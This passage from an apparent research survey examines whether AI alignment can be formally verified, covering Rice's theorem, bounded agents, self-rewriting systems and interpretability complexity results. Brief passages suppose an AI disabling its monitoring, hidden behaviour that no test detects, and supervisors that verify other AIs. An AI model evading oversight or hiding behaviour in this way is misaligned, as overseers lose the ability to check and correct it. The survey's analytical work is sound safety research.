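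The premise is also open to question because safety may not be a property of the program at all. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same help may become dangerous, although the program and its output have not changed. The impossibility proofs avoid this problem by assuming an exact definition of safety. Melo and colleagues take the judge as given, but say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Without an exact definition, Rice's theorem does not apply, but nobody can prove that a system is safe either.

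### A model in a loop

Whether AI systems form a Turing-complete class depends on what we count as the system. A single forward pass always stops, but an AI agent consists of a model and ordinary software that calls it repeatedly, adds each output to the next input, and lets the model read and write files.

Such an agent can be Turing-complete even if the model does very little. The files can serve as a Turing machine's tape, and the software can give the model the machine's current state and the symbol under its head. The model then only has to return the right entry from the machine's table, and some universal machines have fewer than 30 entries. Given unlimited storage and time, the agent can run any program written on the tape.

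Theorists have also asked whether a model can use the text it generates as its memory instead of files. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing-complete if their numbers can have unlimited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers can carry out a Turing machine's steps in that text. In the same year, Qiu and colleagues constructed a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Li and Wang proved in 2025 that fixed-precision numbers are enough for Turing-completeness, provided that the context window, the text the model can take into account, grows with the memory the program needs.

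The result about prompts means the argument can be made about one model instead of a class of models. As with Turing's universal machine, no procedure can decide, for every prompt, whether this model will ever produce a given output, so selecting the model in advance does not help.

However, whether the model is harmless on every prompt is a single question, and here it is easy to answer. A model that can compute every computable function will compute a harmful one on some prompt, so it isn't safe unless something outside it blocks its harmful outputs.

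All these proofs use hand-chosen weights. A trained model that occasionally misreads a symbol does not simulate a Turing machine exactly, and only measurement can show how far it gets through a long program.

### Limits on memory and steps

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can certify the alignment of Turing-complete architectures. Turing-completeness requires unlimited storage, which no real system has. Agarwal acknowledges in a remark that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, because their context windows and numerical precision are fixed. For these models, Agarwal relies on the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks.

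A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens must eventually stop or start repeating itself if it always picks the token with the highest score. Once the window is full, the text in it determines the next token, and the number of possible texts is finite, though it has about 4.7 million digits. In principle, we can therefore decide whether the model will stop or repeat itself.

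A limit on the number of steps simplifies matters further. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper, that operators already cut a language model off after a fixed number of tokens, in case it never produces an end token. An agent that keeps calling the model can still run forever, so they propose a counter for the agent as a whole. An agent that may call its model at most k times behaves like one network k times as deep, combined with the surrounding software. If everything it reads also has a maximum length, there are finitely many cases, and every question about its behaviour is decidable.

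Both limits are necessary. Melo and colleagues write that ensuring a system halts also makes its other properties decidable, but this is true only if inputs have a maximum length, as they assume for neural networks. Q always halts, but no procedure can decide, for every T and I, whether Q is harmless on all inputs.

Defenders of the impossibility argument reply that such limits are technicalities, because a question that would take more steps than the universe has time for is no more answerable than an undecidable one. Melo and colleagues partly agree. They want to limit a system's running time to something like 2⁸⁰ steps, because a limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the number of possible states of a megabit of memory, would be no limit in practice. Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. In the published paper they add that checking any finite computer takes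 a much larger one, which in turn needs a larger one still. This is wrong about memory, since a second copy of the machine and a counter are enough to find out whether it halts, but the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the memory.

Defenders reply in part with the time-limited variant of the halting proof, which shows that no procedure can predict n steps of every program in much less than n steps. A fixed time horizon therefore removes the undecidability but leaves most of the practical problem. For example, whether a system will do harm in the next ten years is decidable, but if the system could be any program, no general method is much faster in the worst case than running it for ten years.

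The theorem is still about the worst case over all programs, and individual programs can be much easier to predict. No computer could run the five-state Turing machine Skelet #1 long enough to reach its loop, but a proof checked in Coq shows that it never halts.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying whether a policy (a rule that maps an AI's inputs to its actions) is safe is coNP-complete, and warns that for powerful AI the check could take longer than the age of the universe. That may be true of some systems, but we can't tell which ones from the completeness result.

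*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) offers another reply to limits of the kind that Melo and colleagues propose. Gumbau Mezquita grants that we can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that a general AI may end up on other hardware or in another form. A certificate would then have to cover every possible finite configuration, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem makes undecidable. This would matter if people had to approve all configurations at once, but they can instead approve each one before it is used, if they are able to check even one.

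### Finitely many tests

Agarwal adds an argument that doesn't require Turing-completeness. A verifier with limited time can test only finitely many inputs, so a system might behave well on those and badly on others. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier whose tests all fall outside that gap cannot tell the aligned classifier from the misaligned one.

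But a verifier that can read the program needs no tests in this example, because the program contains the threshold. The argument works only against verifiers that treat the system as a black box, although Agarwal applies it to every verifier that runs in polynomial time. Agarwal combines it with the other results into a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. For ReLU networks, the NP-hardness result alone implies this if P ≠ NP.

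Agarwal also illustrates the trilemma with an experiment. Interval analysis of a trained network with 32 hidden units proved that the network's output stayed above 0.5 on at most 49% of a square region of inputs. Agarwal attributes the failure on the rest to the theorem about finite tests, but interval analysis doesn't test inputs. A simpler explanation is that interval analysis is imprecise, as it can be even for a network with two units. Exact verifiers handle much larger networks than Agarwal's.

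Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar argument. For any verifier that inspects the system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage, there is a sequence of systems that behave correctly on the inspected inputs and incorrectly on all the others, so the verifier approves every one of them. The argument also applies only to verifiers that look at behaviour alone.

Both arguments are good reasons not to treat benchmark scores as guarantees. Agarwal points out that all current methods of evaluating alignment rely on such tests, and recommends that any safety claim state which inputs it covers, what probability of error it allows and what it leaves out.

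### Systems that rewrite themselves

An AI system that can rewrite its own code might lose a property P that people have already verified. Gumbau Mezquita represents one round of rewriting as a procedure Φ that turns any program into its successor, and assumes that the function the successor computes depends only on the function the original computes. "Has P if and only if its successor has P" is then a semantic property. It is non-trivial if at least one program gains or loses P under Φ and at least one does neither. In that case, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether rewriting will make it gain or lose P.

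Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when we know a program has P now, no procedure can determine whether its successor will have it. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In it, P is the property of stopping on every input, and the successor does what the original did on input 0 but runs forever on all other inputs. No successor has P, so for a program known to have P, a procedure can always answer correctly that its successor will not.

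The inference does hold for a more realistic kind of rewriting, in which a system replaces itself with whatever program it writes. Since a harmless system can write any program as its successor, deciding whether the successor is harmless is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program is.

Gumbau Mezquita draws the broader conclusion from this that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose function has stopped changing, which the paper classes as narrow rather than general AI. But a fixed outer program can run an inner program and never pass on the output 7. The inner program can rewrite itself without limit, and the function of the whole system may keep changing, but a short proof shows that the system will never output 7. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restrictions on rewriting can avoid the theorem, but describes them as a sacrifice of generality. This example loses little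 generality, since the system can still compute any function that never returns 7.

A second AI could also check the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this only moves the problem, because a supervisor capable of understanding a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. That would be true if the supervisor had to work out by itself whether the first system is safe. But if the first system has to provide a proof, the supervisor can be a simple proof checker, like Coq in the proof of S(5).

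### Choosing what to build

The most doubtful premise is that assurance requires a procedure that is right about every system. Developers only have to certify the AIs they want to use, and they are free to choose ones they can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this argument because, in their view, formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They argued that a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would need a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as its input.

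However, a system can run arbitrary programs and still have proven properties. The seL4 kernel runs any programs its users choose, in any language. Under its stated assumptions, the proof that it keeps one program's secrets from another holds whatever those programs do. The proof doesn't depend on predicting what the programs will compute, which nobody can do in general.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, overlook this possibility. They argue that a sufficiently general AI will behave unpredictably, so perfect alignment is unattainable, and they propose that AI agents with differing goals could keep one another in check. To explore this, they held ten ethical debates among language models, with 1,029 comments in all. Open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones, but the experiment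 did not test whether a mixture of agents would prevent harm.

Melo and colleagues describe how to build systems that provably have a given property. They begin with a finite set of models that provably have the property and a set of operations that preserve it. Every system built from these also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. They also propose a simpler construction that works for any model that always halts. A judge checks each output, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a fixed, approved output instead. This requires no analysis of the model, but the judge has to run every time and the substitute outputs may be useless.

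The guarantee also depends on how reliable the judge is. Großmann points out that individually harmless answers can add up to harmful information, which a judge that checks one output at a time would miss. He also cites a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and others, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

A stronger defense of the impossibility argument is that AI companies train networks to perform well, not to be easy to prove things about, and training produces billions of numbers without a proof of how the network will behave. Großmann adds that a finite amount of training feedback doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the intended objective or will keep behaving well in new conditions.

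This is true, and the freedom to build provable systems matters little if nobody uses it. But it is a fact about how companies currently build AI, and it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem gives no reason to think that a trained network is as hard to analyse as the worst program, or that it is easy to analyse. Some researchers do train networks to be easier to verify, such as the image classifiers that α,β-CROWN checked, though this makes them somewhat less accurate.

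A program's size doesn't determine how hard it is to analyse either. Alfonseca and colleagues compared the problem to the Busy Beaver game. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 five-state machines halt, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to analyse. The proof of S(5) has since settled all of those machines. Antihydra, with only six states, is still unsettled, while the far larger seL4 has a correctness proof.

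Großmann's position is more moderate than his title suggests. He accepts that worst-case results leave many restricted systems verifiable, but argues that those results matter to anyone who wants a general guarantee. Such a guarantee could mean a method that works for every system, which Rice's theorem rules out, or a proof that covers every situation one system might meet. The theorem allows such a proof, and CompCert has one.

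For an AI that acts in the world, the harder part of such a proof is describing the world. A proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), combines a verifier with a safety specification and a mathematical model of the environment. Großmann replies with two serious objections that don't depend on computability. He argues that the guarantees depend on the model being accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. He also notes that without a guarantee, even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times.

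The impossibility argument applies in full to a regulator who promises to use a fixed automatic procedure to rule correctly on any program a company submits. If the programs are unrestricted, every such procedure will approve some unsafe ones, reject some safe ones, or sometimes fail to answer. The regulator could instead require companies to submit a safety proof with each system and check only the proof, which is decidable. Gumbau Mezquita lists the same idea, known as proof-carrying code, among the ways to contain an AI. In that version, the AI must prove that each action is safe before taking it. The drawback is that it can't take a safe action if the proof is too complex for the checker to accept.

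## What the limits mean for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. They usually study one network of known size, not every program a company might submit to a regulator. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it.

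Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights, but nobody wrote them to be understood. One small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised the method only after studying the network.

### Three aims and their limits

People want at least three different things from an explanation of a network:

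| Aim | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about all inputs | The network never gives a certain answer | Verifying ReLU networks is hard in the worst case |
| An estimate of how often something happens | The network gives that answer less than once in a billion uses | Random tests rarely show rare events |
| An explanation that helps a person predict | The network finds the largest number by attending to it | Small, faithful explanations can be hard to find and to check |

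Rice's theorem causes none of these obstacles. A network with fixed-width arithmetic and a maximum input length has finitely many inputs, so running all of them would settle the first question, and counting the results would settle the second. The third is about how the network computes, an intensional property that the theorem doesn't cover. The remaining obstacle is the amount of work needed to get an answer.

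*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 blog post, argues that the computation required is prohibitive for advanced AI, because such systems will probably be computationally irreducible, so nobody can predict what they do faster than by running them. The time-limited version of the halting proof supports this for some programs, but it applies only to prediction methods that must be right about every program.

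One reader replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. We can't predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The post accepts that such coarse predictions are possible but objects that their scope is limited. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because many safety questions are coarse. For example, asking whether a system will ever try to disable its monitoring is more like asking who will win a chess game than asking what the next move will be.

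### The cost of finding a circuit

Much interpretability research looks for circuits. Here a circuit is a subset of a network's units and the connections between them. It is sufficient for an input if it still gives the network's output when we switch off all the other units. Smaller circuits should be easier to understand.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-hard. One of their proofs starts from the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Given some points, with lines joining some of the pairs, the problem is to decide whether there are k points that are all joined to one another.

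We can build a network with one input, one unit for each point, one unit for each line, and one output. The point units copy the input. A line unit is active only if the units for both its ends are active. The output is 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 line units are active, which is the number of lines in a clique of k points, where every two points are joined. If the drawing has fewer lines than that, it has no clique of k points. Otherwise, the full network outputs 1 on input 1.

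A circuit that also outputs 1 must contain the input, the output, k(k − 1)/2 line units and the point units at their ends. If it contains only k point units, all those lines run between the same k points, which therefore form a clique. So the network has a sufficient circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exactly when such a clique exists.

In a later paper, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified many such questions. Some ask about a single known input, and others ask about every possible input:

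| Question about a network | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a sufficient circuit of at most u units exist? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can switching off at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k units include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
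| Which units respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one unit it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |

Σ₂ᵖ is a complexity class above NP. We can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it once, but checking it for all inputs is hard because we have to show that there is no input on which the circuit and the network differ. SAT solvers, which handle many practical NP-complete problems well, can therefore help directly with finding a circuit for a single input but not with finding one for all inputs.

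Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast procedure always comes within a fixed number of units of the smallest sufficient circuit, or gets as close to it as we like in percentage terms. Looking only for small circuits in shallow networks doesn't help either. A network with 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten units, and the number grows rapidly with the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case.

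The problem in the last row of the table is easy because binary search can solve it. The full network gives the right output, and we can assume that the network with every unit switched off doesn't. So if we switch the units off one by one, in any order, some step must break the output. Finding such a step takes only about 20 runs, even for a million units. The units still on just before that step form a circuit that works, and the next unit to be switched off is one it needs. But thousands of the circuit's other units may be superfluous.

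Many practical tools also remove one component at a time and keep it out if the output hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these tools find circuits like the ones in the last row, with some parts that matter and others that don't. This could explain why different tools often find different circuits for the same behaviour. Newer tools are faster. For example, CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), runs in polynomial time without the interventions on the network that earlier tools rely on. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time tool can always find the smallest circuit.

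### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit that matches the network on test inputs may fail on slightly different ones. To rule this out for small changes, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join the network and a proposed circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use the network verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount within a small region around given images.

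They removed components one at a time from small image classifiers. One version tested each removal on sampled inputs, and the other accepted it only with a proof:

| Images | Sampled: time and size | Sampled: share that held throughout the region | Proved: time and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 0.23 s, 16.5 parts | 46.5% | 2,971 s, 19.2 parts |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.31 s, 12.6 parts | 19.2% | 612 s, 15.8 parts |
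| GTSRB, traffic signs | 0.11 s, 28.9 parts | 27.6% | 991 s, 29.6 parts |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 0.01 s, 5.8 parts | 9.5% | 180 s, 6.8 parts |

The proved circuits held throughout the region in every case, as their proofs ensure, and were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. So the sampled circuits failed mainly because they left out a few parts that matter. Finding the proved circuits took thousands of times longer, even though the networks were far smaller than a language model, and the guarantees cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images.

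Even with a perfect check of whether a circuit is faithful, a search that removes one part at a time can stop when removing several parts together would still leave a faithful circuit. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network adds the outputs of three parts, ignoring carries, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The first part outputs the bit x₂, and the other two both output x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Removing any single part changes the output, so the search stops with all three parts, even though the first alone gives x₂. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions on the check under which this can't happen, because adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

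Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied the related question of which inputs a system needs. If a Boolean circuit computes the system's decisions, checking that it can do without one particular input is coNP-complete. In one example, a digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its predictions on 510 test images, but fifteen were needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations of block values.

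Simas could settle this without trying every input because the classifier was a decision tree, a flowchart of checks on the blocks. Each end point of the tree covers a simple set of inputs and gives one prediction, so comparing the end points in pairs is enough. A neural network has no such list of end points. The example shows that an explanation can pass every test and still be wrong about inputs that the system accepts. It also shows that a system's structure can make it possible to verify, with little computation, that an explanation holds for all of those inputs.

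### Explanations that shorten proofs

Understanding a network can also make a proof about it shorter. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer and one attention head, the component that decides how much weight to give each position. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

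Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks find the largest number. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, almost regardless of which number comes last. The rest of the network copies whichever number receives the most attention, so the network returns the largest.

They then proved lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a theorem that, for any network of this design, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. A longer calculation makes the proof longer.

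| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 64⁴ inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer on certain inputs made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. The third proof can avoid checking every combination of three numbers because the attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

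The refinement in the last row deals with a problem like the false alarm about x − y. Suppose f depends on x and y, g depends on y and z, and we want the smallest value of f + g without trying all combinations of the three. Let f = 10y and g = z − 10y, where y and z are each 0 or 1. The smallest sum is 0. If we minimise f and g separately, we get 0 and −10, for a bound of −10, because the two minimums use different values of y. But we can move the average of g over z, ½ − 10y, from the second part to the first. The parts then become ½ and z − ½. Their minimums are ½ and −½, so the bound is exactly 0. Knowing that g depends mostly on y suggests this step.

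The explanation made the proofs far shorter but weakened the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Proofs can therefore be used to evaluate an explanation, since a wrong or incomplete one leads to a long proof or a poor bound.

The method struggled with small deviations that nobody could explain. The matrix of attention scores is the product of several smaller matrices, each close to a simple one. The actual deviation in the product is small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the separate deviations could combine. That bound was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof established almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation, in terms people can follow, of why such errors don't accumulate.

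Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Proofs based on explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound. These are toy tasks and the speed-up is modest, but the proofs did distinguish a good explanation from others that had only seemed adequate.

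### Estimating rare behaviour

Random tests can measure common behaviour well without a proof, but they do badly with rare events. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a billion conversations, a million test conversations have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, wants to estimate such rates from the network's structure.

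The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a case where an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If we understand the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate this from about three million samples, one million for each condition, while observing a catastrophe by sampling outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

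This result depends on the independence assumption being true. Mean propagation makes that assumption everywhere. For example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are random bits in the formula "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)". Each bracket is true with probability ¼, so mean propagation gives 1/16. The correct probability is ⅛, because x₂ appears in both brackets and its probability should be counted only once. More careful methods also track correlations through the network. An explanation of a network can identify which correlations matter for the estimate.

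The center expects these explanations to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, not for people to read. They may be as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable. If this approach works, it would achieve the second aim without the third.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that suitable explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned Gowers's principle into a conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs.

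Take a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends that way with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10 we would expect about a thousand such cases, and the chance of none at all is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit and a piece of advice, meets two conditions:

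- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation. It need not be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If V had to reject all such circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most specialists think is false.

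To see why, take any circuit C with n input bits. Build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves them alone if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z otherwise. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when C(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has the surprising property exactly when C never outputs 1, so deciding the property is coNP-hard. (The center's own note has this last step the wrong way round.)

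The center rejected an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, because a verifier could satisfy it by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. Nobody knows whether the present version is true. The center's researchers think that if it is, it probably cannot be proved in ZFC, since a proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by luck. They say that if it turned out to be false, they might stop believing that networks are explainable in their sense and change direction. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the conjecture and one further plausible assumption together imply an arbitrarily stronger version of the conjecture.

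### The matching sampling principle

An explanation of a network is useful for estimation only if it gives better results than running the network. The center therefore set a standard that it calls the matching sampling principle. Write each input as a pair (c, x), where c is a context, such as the topic of a conversation, and x is everything else. The task is to estimate the network's average output over x for a random c. The principle is that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation about as long as the weights, such that for any number N:

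- The estimator takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network N times.
- On average over c, its squared error is no larger than that of taking N random samples.
- The estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it derives its estimate from the structure of the network.

Without the context, the explanation could just state the answer. The last condition has no formal definition, but here is an example. Suppose a network's outputs are 0 or 1, its known structure suggests an average near 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only those 100 inputs as 1, because the known structure doesn't link them to the other inputs. To do better, it needs an explanation of why the output is always 1.

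Explanation also helps when a network has 100 input bits but uses only the first ten. If it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits, sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. If we know which bits matter, we need only 1,024 runs, one for each combination.

The principle also covers arbitrary programs if a cut-off stops them after, say, a million steps, which avoids the halting problem. A related difficulty is that the context c might be the text of a program for the network to run. The explanation is fixed before anyone chooses c, so it couldn't contain the structure of every possible program. Requiring accuracy only on average over c avoids this difficulty.

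*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later statement from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a more modest goal: an estimator that at least matches sampling on random instances of each design, at any precision. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several problems, including one equivalent to finding the probability that a single random ReLU layer outputs all zeros. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than sampling for wide networks of several layers with random weights. Its method passes averages, correlations and similar statistics from one layer to the next, without running the network.

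These results cover only random, untrained networks. According to the post, they are like the base case of a proof by induction, and the next step, covering networks in training, will probably be much harder. By the end of 2025 the center had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, again for random networks. It is reasonable to hope that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will greatly outperform it on trained networks, since they have more structure to exploit, but no result yet confirms this.

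### Would training produce the worst case?

The hardness proofs use artificial networks, such as one built to encode a clique problem. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks as hard to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on the difficulty of real interpretability questions, but that follows only if the networks people study include the hard cases.

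Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing tools disagree with one another and often find unfaithful circuits. This could mean that the problems are hard, or only that the tools are poor. SAT, for example, is NP-complete, but people eventually developed good solvers for it.

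Standard assumptions in cryptography imply that some networks have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce one, because it adjusts the weights to improve results on training examples and does not directly reinforce a behaviour that no example triggers. A person could still hide such behaviour deliberately. A network might also learn to behave differently in rare situations. This needs no cryptography, and random tests would miss it just as easily.

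The center's principle is compatible with such networks because it requires only that a short explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. For practical use, the center proposes a second version, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and is allowed about as much time. The explaining algorithm receives the same random choices as the training algorithm, so in principle it has access to everything that went into the network. A developer could use this method, but it would not work for an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

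The method also requires trust in the explanation, because the estimator doesn't have to check it. Coq, by contrast, checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. The center considers this trust acceptable when the explanation comes from an algorithm that followed the training. It would be less acceptable if the developer had a reason to mislead the auditor.

### What decompilers can do

Interpretability researchers often compare their work to reverse engineering software. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable source code, but it cannot recover the original exactly because compiling discards most names and comments, and different sources, such as x + x and 2x, can compile to the same instruction. Even separating a compiled program's code from its data is undecidable.

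Analysts still use decompilers, but they treat the output as a draft. They work out what one function does, name it, and move on to the functions that call it. When a guess matters, they run the program to check it. A mistake in one place usually leaves the rest of the draft usable. Sharkey and colleagues describe the reverse engineering of software and of neural networks as the same three steps: divide the object into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals.

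The first step, dividing the system into parts, is harder for neural networks than for programs. Programmers divide their work into functions, and compilers preserve many of those divisions. A network has layers, units and attention heads, but researchers have found that a single unit or head often responds to several unrelated things. Dividing a network into these components therefore doesn't yield parts that each do one thing, and there is no agreed way to divide it better.

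In other respects a network is easier to study than a compiled program. Researchers know exactly which numbers are weights and what the computer does with them. They can also change any internal value, so they can test a proposed explanation directly by checking whether the output changes as predicted.

An analyst who finds a security hole with a decompiler has learned something true about the program, even without understanding most of it. An incomplete explanation of a network can be useful in the same way, since a researcher who finds a harmful mechanism can confirm it by experiment. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, because it may be in a part of the network that nobody has explained.
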